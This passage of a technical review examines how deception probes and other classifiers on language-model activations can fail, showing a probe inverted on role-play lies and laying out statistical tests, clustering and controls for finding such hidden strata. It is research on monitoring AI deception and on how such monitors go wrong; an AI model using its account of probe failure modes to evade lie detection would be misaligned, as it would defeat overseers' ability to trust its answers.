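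Worst-cluster accuracy can still serve as a warning. For the faces, the ordinary classifier was 95.7% accurate overall and 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster. This overestimates its accuracy on the true worst subclass, which was 40.3%, but is low enough to prompt a closer look.

### Which subgroups the clusters match

Images tend to cluster by their visible features. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, divided X-rays and skin images into 15 clusters, using features from a general image model and the tested classifier's predictions. The clusters matched the colour and size of skin lesions and the artificial marks that the researchers had added to X-rays, but not patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

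Accuracy differed more between these clusters than between groups defined by the recorded patient and image data. In one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, the classifier was right only 5% of the time. The clustering method may account for part of such differences. Almost all the lesions in the dataset are benign, so a cluster formed largely from images that the classifier labels malignant will consist mostly of false positives, whatever the images have in common.

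Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues used clusters to identify a possible cause, then tested it. The clusters on which the classifiers performed best and worst differed in how many images had drains. In one X-ray collection, the difference in AUROC between the sexes was no longer significant once they gave the men and women in the test set equal proportions of drains.

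They then applied the method to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed heart monitor cables in the images. To check, they labelled 100 images from each of four clusters.

| Images | With cables, best cluster | With cables, worst cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The pattern suggests that the classifier treats cables as a sign of disease. Clustering reduced the labelling to 400 images, but it was a person who recognised the cables.

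A few labels can also guide the grouping itself. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted properties such as age group and image quality from each image and calibrated the predictions on a small labelled set. On photographs of the retina, the resulting groups matched the patient's age group, the property most closely tied to errors, for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.6% for clusters based on images alone. Most of the benefit came from labelling between 2% and 5% of the data. On chest X-rays, however, clusters of heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the classifier did better, matching the relevant property for 84.2% of images, compared with 70.5% for the calibrated groups. Like schema completion, the calibrated method starts from a list of properties, so it can't reveal one that isn't on the list.

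### Training on the wrong groups

A performance gap between two groups doesn't make them the right groups for worst-group training. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built four datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanied the label. In the chest X-rays, for example, the label was fluid around the lungs and the feature was a pacemaker. The feature matched the label in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other, so a classifier that relied on it would perform differently on the two. In the test data, the feature was unrelated to the label.

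The next table shows accuracy on the worse-performing of the two groups, which are the two sexes in the X-ray data. Each figure is an average over worst-group training and a simpler method that samples every training group equally.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 |
| Sex, or its equivalent | 0.694 |
| Random groups | 0.693 |
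| Misleading feature combined with label | 0.779 |
| Feature, label and sex combined | 0.792 |

Reweighting men and women, the groups that showed the gap, did not shrink it, because the pacemaker remained just as informative about the label. Grouping by pacemaker and label lets the method give more weight to the cases where the pacemaker points to the wrong label. The two reweighting methods still beat ordinary training when up to half of these group labels were corrupted, which may help explain why GEORGE improved results on the faces with such an impure cluster. But someone who doesn't know whether the clusters relate to the cause of the errors could do better with ordinary training.

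### Low accuracy without an inversion

Most of these studies report lower accuracy or AUROC in a subgroup, which does not necessarily mean that the ranking is reversed. The ordinary classifier's 40.3% accuracy on the blond men in the face dataset doesn't show a reversal either. All of these men have the label "blond", so the figure only means that most of them scored below the cut-off, and they may still have scored above men who aren't blond. In the negation experiments, accuracy below 50% did imply a reversed ranking because about half of the statements were true.

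GEORGE clusters each class separately, so each cluster contains only one class and has no AUROC of its own. Accuracy within each cluster is not enough to reveal a reversal. With a cut-off halfway between the average scores of lies and honest answers, the constructed deception probe correctly classifies 98% of the persona lies and 98% of the honest factual answers, but almost none of the honest persona answers or factual lies. A classifier that flags every persona dialogue and nothing else would have nearly the same accuracies, with 100% in place of 98%, but unlike the probe it would not rank answers backwards within each kind of text. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to match the cluster of persona lies with the cluster of honest persona answers and compare their scores.

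The features differ too. An image classifier's last hidden layer is trained to predict the label, so the differences that remain there are likely to affect its decisions. A language model's activations aren't trained to separate lies from honest answers, and they also vary with topic, length, format and much else. Clusters may follow any of these without identifying where a probe fails, which is a problem for the tests in the next section. Features from general image models are a closer comparison. Clustering on them nearly solved the problem with blond men but did worse than clustering on the classifier's own features in Sohoni and colleagues' other three tasks.

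## Tests for hidden strata in activation data

Clustering activations may not reveal where a probe fails, so an investigator who suspects an inversion should start with recorded properties, then turn to known properties that never varied in the data, and search for unknown ones last. Some of the tests for doing this have been tried on activations, while others are standard in statistics but have not been tried on them.

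| Situation | Already in use on activations | Borrowed from statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded strata | A separate AUROC for each stratum | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel, Breslow–Day and Gail–Simon tests |
| Known property that never varied | New data for the missing combinations; comparison with the prompt text | |
| Unknown strata | Spread of difference vectors; clustering; second-order terms | Mixtures of regressions; automated searches for reversals |
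| Controls | Shuffling labels between whole tasks; networks with random weights | Shuffling labels inside strata |

### The AUROC table

Suppose a file holds 100 lies and 100 honest answers. Science and finance questions each supply 45 lies and 45 honest answers, and role-play supplies 10 of each. The pooled AUROC is 0.75. To break this figure down, the investigator computes AUROC(s, t) by comparing the lies from each stratum s with the honest answers from each stratum t.

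| Lies from | Honest, science | Honest, finance | Honest, role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Finance | 0.96 | **0.82** | 0.71 |
| Role-play | 0.64 | 0.31 | **0.20** |

The diagonal entries give the probe's sign within each stratum, and the probe is inverted on role-play. The other entries, which Kallus and Zhou call xAUC, depend partly on whether one stratum scores higher than another overall. A probe that ranks examples correctly within both strata can still produce an off-diagonal entry of 0.44, so that entry does not indicate an inversion.

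Role-play makes up a tenth of each class, so only 1% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare two role-play answers. If the AUROC on those pairs alone rose from 0 to 1, the pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.01.

Researchers routinely compute these entries separately when they use probes, and should do so before any formal test. This can't reveal strata within the recorded ones, because each diagonal entry is itself a pooled AUROC.

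### How many labelled examples a stratum needs

The role-play entry rests on ten lies and ten honest answers. If scores were unrelated to honesty, the standard error of an AUROC from m lies and n honest answers would be

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With ten examples of each class, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is √(21/1200), or about 0.13. An AUROC of 0.20 is 2.3 standard errors below 0.5, and a useless probe would score at least that far from 0.5, in either direction, about 2% of the time. So even this small stratum gives reasonable evidence of an inversion.

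A sample of this size won't always detect an inversion. The AUROC has to be 0.23 or lower to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true AUROC is 0.2, about two thirds of samples will meet that threshold. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the chance of detection is above 90%. Weak inversions require far more data. If the true AUROC is 0.4, an 80% chance of detection requires about 130 lies and 130 honest answers. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, so ten rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions.

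### Three tests from medical statistics

With many small strata, an investigator may want one test for all of them. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the evidence for an association inside strata. For each stratum i, count the lies the probe flags, Aᵢ, and the number expected if flags were unrelated to honesty, Eᵢ (the number of lies times the share of all answers flagged). The statistic is

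(Σ (Aᵢ − Eᵢ))² / Σ Vᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the variance of Aᵢ when there is no association. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The differences are added before squaring, so a positive difference in one stratum cancels a negative one in another.

The Breslow–Day test checks whether the odds ratio differs between strata. It finds the single odds ratio that best fits all strata and calculates how many flagged lies that ratio predicts in each one. It then squares the difference between the observed and predicted counts in each stratum, divides by the variance of the count, and adds up the results. A large value shows that the association varies in strength, but not whether it changes sign.

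The Gail–Simon test is designed for qualitative interactions. Let Dᵢ be the effect in stratum i and sᵢ its standard error. The test statistic is the smaller of two sums of (Dᵢ/sᵢ)², one over the strata with positive effects and the other over those with negative effects. It is large only if there is good evidence for both signs. The 5% threshold is 2.71 for two strata and 4.23 for three.

The next table applies the tests to four invented files. Each has two strata with 50 lies and 50 honest answers.

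| Stratum 1: lies, honest answers flagged | Stratum 2: lies, honest answers flagged | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | Breslow–Day | Gail–Simon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35, 15 | 35, 15 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 45, 5 | 30, 20 | 49.5 | 23.2 | 0 |
| 15, 35 | 15, 35 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 35, 15 | 15, 35 | 0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |

In the last file, the effect in either stratum alone would be highly significant, but the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is exactly zero. In the third file, the probe is inverted in every stratum, and the Gail–Simon test is not significant because no stratum has a positive effect. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is the same for the third file as for the first, and only the common odds ratio (0.18 instead of 5.4) shows the direction. An odds ratio below 1 within strata and above 1 in the pooled data is a Simpson reversal.

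The Gail–Simon test also works on AUROCs, with Dᵢ equal to the AUROC minus 0.5. For the file with science, finance and role-play, the sum over negative Dᵢ is 0.09/0.0175 = 5.1, and the sum over positive Dᵢ is about 62. The smaller sum exceeds the critical value of 4.23, so the change of sign is significant.

The other two tests need a cut-off, which can discard most of the evidence. The constructed deception probe has an AUROC of 0.08 in both strata. In a file of 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, with the cut-off halfway between the two class averages, it flags 880 of the 900 persona lies, all 100 honest persona answers, none of the 100 factual lies and 20 of the 900 honest factual answers. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is 4.5, which is barely significant, because almost every persona dialogue scores above the cut-off and almost every factual answer scores below it. Using each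 stratum's own median as its cut-off avoids this problem.

### Filling the empty cells

None of these tests helps if every lie came from role-play and every honest answer came from factual questions. Such a dataset contains only two of the four combinations of label and format, so the AUROC table has a single entry, which compares role-play lies with honest factual answers. The investigator has to produce the two missing combinations, honest role-play answers and lies in response to factual questions. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and Jayabahu's rival trials served the same purpose.

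New cells allow two comparisons. Let a be the change in activation from an honest answer to a lie, and b the change from factual questions to role-play, at right angles to a. A difference-of-means probe fitted on the two original cells has w = a + b. Comparing the two new cells with each other gives a class difference of

w · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²,

which is negative if format moves the activations further than lying does. This reveals which feature the probe mainly follows. Comparing a new cell with the old cell in the same format gives w · a = |a|², which is positive. Only the second comparison measures the sign within a stratum, and a probe can fail the first and pass the second.

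An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B made the first comparison for 37 text features. For example, one probe was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code. A single strength per feature accounted for most of the results. Strengths estimated without a given pair of features correctly predicted which of the two the probe would follow in 96.5% of cases. They also closely matched how far each feature moved the average activation, as the formula implies. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt hardly changed what a token-averaged probe learned. A deception probe fitted on two cells is therefore likely to follow whatever else differs between them.

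This method covers only properties the investigator has thought of, and the number of cells grows quickly. Five yes-or-no properties and the label make 64 cells. Varying one property at a time takes 12, but misses a reversal that occurs only when two properties are combined.

### Comparing the probe with the prompt

Some cells can't be filled because no such input can exist. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) compared eight school and university subjects that mainly test knowledge, such as anatomy, with eight that mainly test reasoning, such as formal logic. An anatomy question can't be moved into formal logic, so they instead checked how well the prompt's text alone predicted the label.

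Their probes read the last token of the prompt in five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They tested the probes on subjects missing from the fitting data and got scores of 0.78 to 0.81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally. They then reduced the activations and the prompt's character sequences to 64 numbers each and fitted the same kind of classifier to both. The activations scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher, and the difference was not significant in any model.

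They also subtracted the part of each activation that the text features could predict. The two groups of subjects were then no longer significantly separable at the 1% level set in advance, but the adjusted activations still identified individual subjects, so the adjustment had not erased everything. The similar experiment by Sahoo and colleagues did not include this check.

A text baseline can change how we interpret a probe's accuracy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict whether a Llama model would obey the system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but a baseline using surface features of the prompts reached about 0.80. The probe therefore beat the text baseline by about 17 points, compared with 47 points over chance.

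Comparing a probe with a text baseline detects shortcuts that a simple text classifier can find, but it may miss subtler cues, such as a writing style spread over a whole dialogue. It also can't show whether the probe keeps the same sign in every stratum, since a probe can beat the baseline on mixed data and still be inverted in one stratum.

### Scattered difference vectors

If the strata are unknown but the data contain a lie and an honest answer to each question, checking the individual pairs is a test that takes little computation. For pair i, let δᵢ be the activation for the lie minus the activation for the honest answer. The average of the δᵢ is the difference-of-means direction w, and the probe ranks pair i correctly exactly when w · δᵢ is positive. Over the fitting pairs, w · δᵢ averages |w|², so the probe can't rank them all incorrectly. A minority stratum with the opposite sign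 would show up as a group of pairs with negative cosines between δᵢ and w.

For example, suppose the two directions for truth from the section on negation have lengths 1 and 1.5, and w is fit on 80% affirmative statements. Without noise, the affirmative pairs have a cosine of 0.97 with w, and the negated pairs have a cosine of −0.14. With noise, the cosines of both groups move towards zero and may overlap.

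Steering experiments support the idea that this spread matters. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference vectors from 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours and added each average to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. This made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the test questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with more scattered difference vectors had more of these failures and smaller average effects. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had earlier measured such failures on 40 datasets.

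These are correlations across behaviours in one model, and they concern the model's answers, not a probe's ranking. Scatter also has causes other than strata. For example, many of the questions are multiple choice, and the answer showing the behaviour is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". The difference vectors then include the difference between the two letters, and its sign depends on which letter shows the behaviour. An investigator could check for this by splitting the pairs by letter.

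The choice of pairs also affects the cosines, though not the average vector, as Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Pairing a lie from role-play with an honest answer about science, for example, would add the difference in topic to δᵢ. Comparing directions between datasets can't replace looking at the pairs. Seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviour gave vectors that steered about equally well, even though the cosines between them were as low as 0.07.

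### Clustering without the label

An algorithm can also propose strata. The investigator then labels a few examples from each cluster and computes the probe's AUROC within each cluster. This requires lies and honest answers of the same kind to be in the same cluster, unlike in GEORGE.

Subtracting each class's average before clustering, to remove the label, can fail when the strata contain different proportions of lies and honest answers. In the constructed example, lies average 1.7 and honest answers 0.3. After the subtraction, the persona lies centre on 0.3 and the honest factual answers on −0.3, while the honest persona answers are at 2.7 and the factual lies at −2.7. Clustering would merge the two largest groups, which share neither format nor label. Removing the probe direction w also fails, because in that case w points largely along the difference between formats, so removing it hides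 the strata too.

A safer choice is to cluster activations from before the answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAST* with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. For each of four tasks, they grouped the activations at the last token of the prompt into five clusters. Separately, they took the difference between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer in each cluster. For judging distance, the five difference vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03. For judging spatial relations, one cluster's vector had negative cosines with all the others. But each vector seems to come from a single representative example, so part of the disagreement may be noise. If the prompt instructs the model to lie, it already contains the label, so the investigator should cluster on the user's question alone.

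To make models more truthful, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, clustered the difference vectors themselves and fitted a probe to each cluster. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the share of a small LLaMA model's answers that were both true and informative rose from 23.1% to 42.3%. As a test for strata, the procedure is circular. Suppose the differences along some direction form one normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. Splitting them into two clusters gives averages of about 1.1 and −0.5, which have opposite signs even though there are no strata. New examples cannot confirm the split, because placing them in a cluster requires their labels.

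Clusters also may not match the categories people use. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) clustered the weight vectors of probes for subcategories of harmful content and compared the clusters with the broader categories those subcategories belong to. The best of 32 layers scored 0.072, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Hidden groups with their own slopes

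A mixture of regressions estimates the groups and the associations inside them together. For a probe, each hidden group k would have its own equation,

score = bₖ + cₖ · y + noise,

where y is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. Starting from a guess, the algorithm assigns each input to the groups in proportion to how well their equations fit it, refits the equations with those weights, and repeats. A negative cₖ would indicate an inverted group.

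Scores and labels alone don't determine whether the probe is inverted in every hidden group. Suppose half of the lies score about 2 and half about −1, while half of the honest answers score about 3 and half about 0. Matching 2 with 3 and −1 with 0 gives slopes (lie score minus honest score) of −1 and −1, so the probe is inverted in both groups. Matching 2 with 0 and −1 with 3 fits equally well but gives +2 and −4, so it is inverted in only one. The algorithm needs other information about which inputs belong together. One method, DoGR, clusters inputs on further variables while it fits the regressions. Teng and Lin object that it assumes a normal distribution within each cluster and that its overlapping clusters can be hard to interpret.

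A quadratic probe tests more directly for a direction whose meaning changes, because it can use products of activation coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. In the two-direction model of truth, the coordinate along t_P is τp, where τ is the truth value and p is the polarity. Multiplying this coordinate by p gives τ for both affirmative and negated statements. If a quadratic probe does much better than a linear one on held-out data, the features in its largest products are candidates for the hidden stratum.

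In a small text classifier built as an interpretability puzzle, linear probes on one layer detected seven features almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.487 for whether a text mentions a country. A quadratic probe on eight principal components reached 0.973. The classifier had stored the country feature on its food axis, with country texts near zero and others far from it on either side. Texts that mention a country therefore lie lower on the axis than other texts when they are about food, and higher when they are not. This reversal is a qualitative interaction, which the pooled AUROC does not reveal.

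An activation vector with 8,192 entries has about 34 million second-order terms, so an investigator has to compress the activations first. Keeping eight components reduces this to 36 terms, but those components may not include the relevant feature. The test also needs labelled examples from both strata, so it can't detect a stratum that is missing from the data.

### Automated searches for reversals

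When a file has many metadata columns, a program can test each one for a reversal. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, fit a trend to all the data, then split the data by one other variable at a time and refit the trend in each part. Their program scores each part's trend as +1 if it rises, −1 if it falls, or 0 if it isn't significant, and reports a reversal if the average score and the overall trend have different signs. They used it on data from a question-and-answer site to confirm that answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted overall, but less likely when sessions of the same length were compared.

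For a probe, the trend would be the score's dependence on the label. With three positive strata and one inverted one, the average across strata is +0.5, so the program misses the inversion. If every stratum is too small for a significant result, the average is 0, and the program reports a reversal that may not exist.

A quicker way to screen for Simpson reversals is to check whether the share of lies and the average score both vary with the dividing variable. Alipourfard and colleagues prove that a reversal can't happen unless both do. The screen doesn't rule out a qualitative interaction, which can occur without either kind of variation.

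Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree splits the data repeatedly on several variables, first to make the two classes alike in their other recorded properties, then to separate parts where the effect has opposite signs. In a test with two planted subgroups, it found both, while a competing tree found neither. The user must supply variables that are common causes or that alter the effect, and leave out colliders.

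Neither program can find a property that nobody recorded. Their output also contains many duplicates. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that 20.3% to 47.8% of the reversals in real datasets repeated others. If all the role-play came from one file, "role-play" and "file 3" would produce the same reversal, and counting it twice would exaggerate the evidence.

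### Shuffled labels and dead salmon

A search through many strata will turn up low AUROCs by chance. If a useless probe is scored on 20 strata with ten lies and ten honest answers each, the lowest AUROC will typically be about 0.25. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 strata of this size, an AUROC has to be about 0.10 or lower to count as an inversion. An AUROC of 0.20 counts only with at least 18 examples of each class. Trying several layers multiplies the number of tests. A good alternative is to search one half of the data and test only the suspicious strata on the other half.

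Shuffling the labels shows what a procedure finds by chance, provided the shuffle respects the structure of the data. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad shuffled labels between whole subjects, not single questions, because every question in a subject has the same label. For each of the 12,870 ways to divide 16 subjects into two groups of eight, they chose the best layer again and refitted the probe. On an arbitrary division of the subjects, a probe trained on questions from every subject still gave a significant result, but one tested on unseen subjects did not. With only three datasets on each side, there are ten distinct divisions, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1.

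Shuffling data within strata isolates the effect of composition. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) proposes this as a test for Simpson's paradox. In online shopping data, people paid more the longer they had waited since their last purchase. The trend remained after Lerman shuffled the prices because frequent buyers, who buy cheaper things, still accounted for most of the short waits. It disappeared from the shuffled data when Lerman compared only people with the same number of purchases.

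For the constructed deception probe, shuffling the labels within each format while keeping the scores gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the real labels. When the real value is below the shuffled one, the probe's ranking within strata lowers the pooled AUROC, which here indicates an inversion. This test requires recorded strata, and effects of opposite sign in different strata can cancel, as they do in the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test.

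A third control replaces the language model with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could classify the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a randomly initialised network. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for multiple tests, found apparent responses to human emotions. The activations of a random network still carry information about which words a text contains, so a probe that does as well on them as on the trained model's activations probably relies on the wording. The comparison doesn't reveal whether the probe is inverted anywhere.

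### Why activations can't settle the sign

Every test so far that establishes a sign uses labels from the stratum in question, and this is unavoidable. Suppose every label in the stratum were swapped. The texts and the model would be the same, so the activations would be too. A test that uses only these activations, along with any labels from other strata, must therefore return the same answer before and after the swap. But the swap changes the probe's AUROC on the stratum from a to 1 − a, so unless a is 0.5, the answer about the sign is wrong in one of the two cases. Adding randomness to the test doesn't help, because each answer would have the same probability in both cases.

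Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, and more unlabelled data can't make it identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many claims about the inside of neural networks have this problem, because several incompatible explanations fit the same observations.

A reader can often tell that swapped labels are wrong, because they mark plainly true statements such as "Paris is in France" as false, but this requires reading the text and labelling it. Without labels, the sign has to come from an assumption that rules out one of the two cases. For example, if lies are known to be rare and the scores form a large and a small cluster, the small one probably contains the lies. This inference fails if the small cluster instead contains texts on an unusual topic.

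Knowing the rate of lying in each batch can also help. If 40% of the answers in one batch are lies and 10% in another, and the batches are otherwise alike, their average scores differ by 0.3 times the difference between the average scores of lies and honest answers. This is Goodman's regression with two precincts, and it has the same weakness. If the first batch also contains more role-play, the difference in format can reverse the estimated sign.

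Labeling a few examples from the stratum avoids these assumptions. If the true AUROC is 0.05, comparing the probe's scores on one lie and one honest answer gives the right sign 95% of the time, and the majority result from three independent pairs does so more than 99% of the time.
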